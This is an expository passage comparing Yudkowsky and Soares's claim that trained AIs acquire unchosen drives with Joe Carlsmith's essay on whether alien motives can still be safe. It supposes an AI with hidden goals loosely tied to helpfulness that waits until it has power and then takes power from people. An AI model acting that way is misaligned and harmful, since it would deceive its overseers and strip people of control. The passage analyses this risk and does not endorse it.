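In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AIs instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the training process but not the enormous collection of numbers it produces, so they can't choose what the finished AI wants. They get whatever drives happened to lead to good behaviour in training. The book compares this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people also enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly come to want something only loosely connected to helping, and the difference might not matter until the AI had the power to get what it wanted.

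In 2001, Yudkowsky also expected programmers to make serious mistakes, but he pictured an architecture in which they could deliberately give the AI a wish to correct those mistakes. On the book's account of modern training, there is no obvious place to put such a wish.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether strange drives have to be fatal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he compares them to the way image recognition systems see. These systems make mistakes no person would make, and pictures that wouldn't fool a human can fool them, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike those in their training. An AI with alien motives might likewise be reliable enough at one very important thing, turning down chances to take power from people. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky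 and Soares that this could work. He still thinks that depending on it with AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, and that developers who have to try it with earlier generations should move to a different approach as fast as they can.
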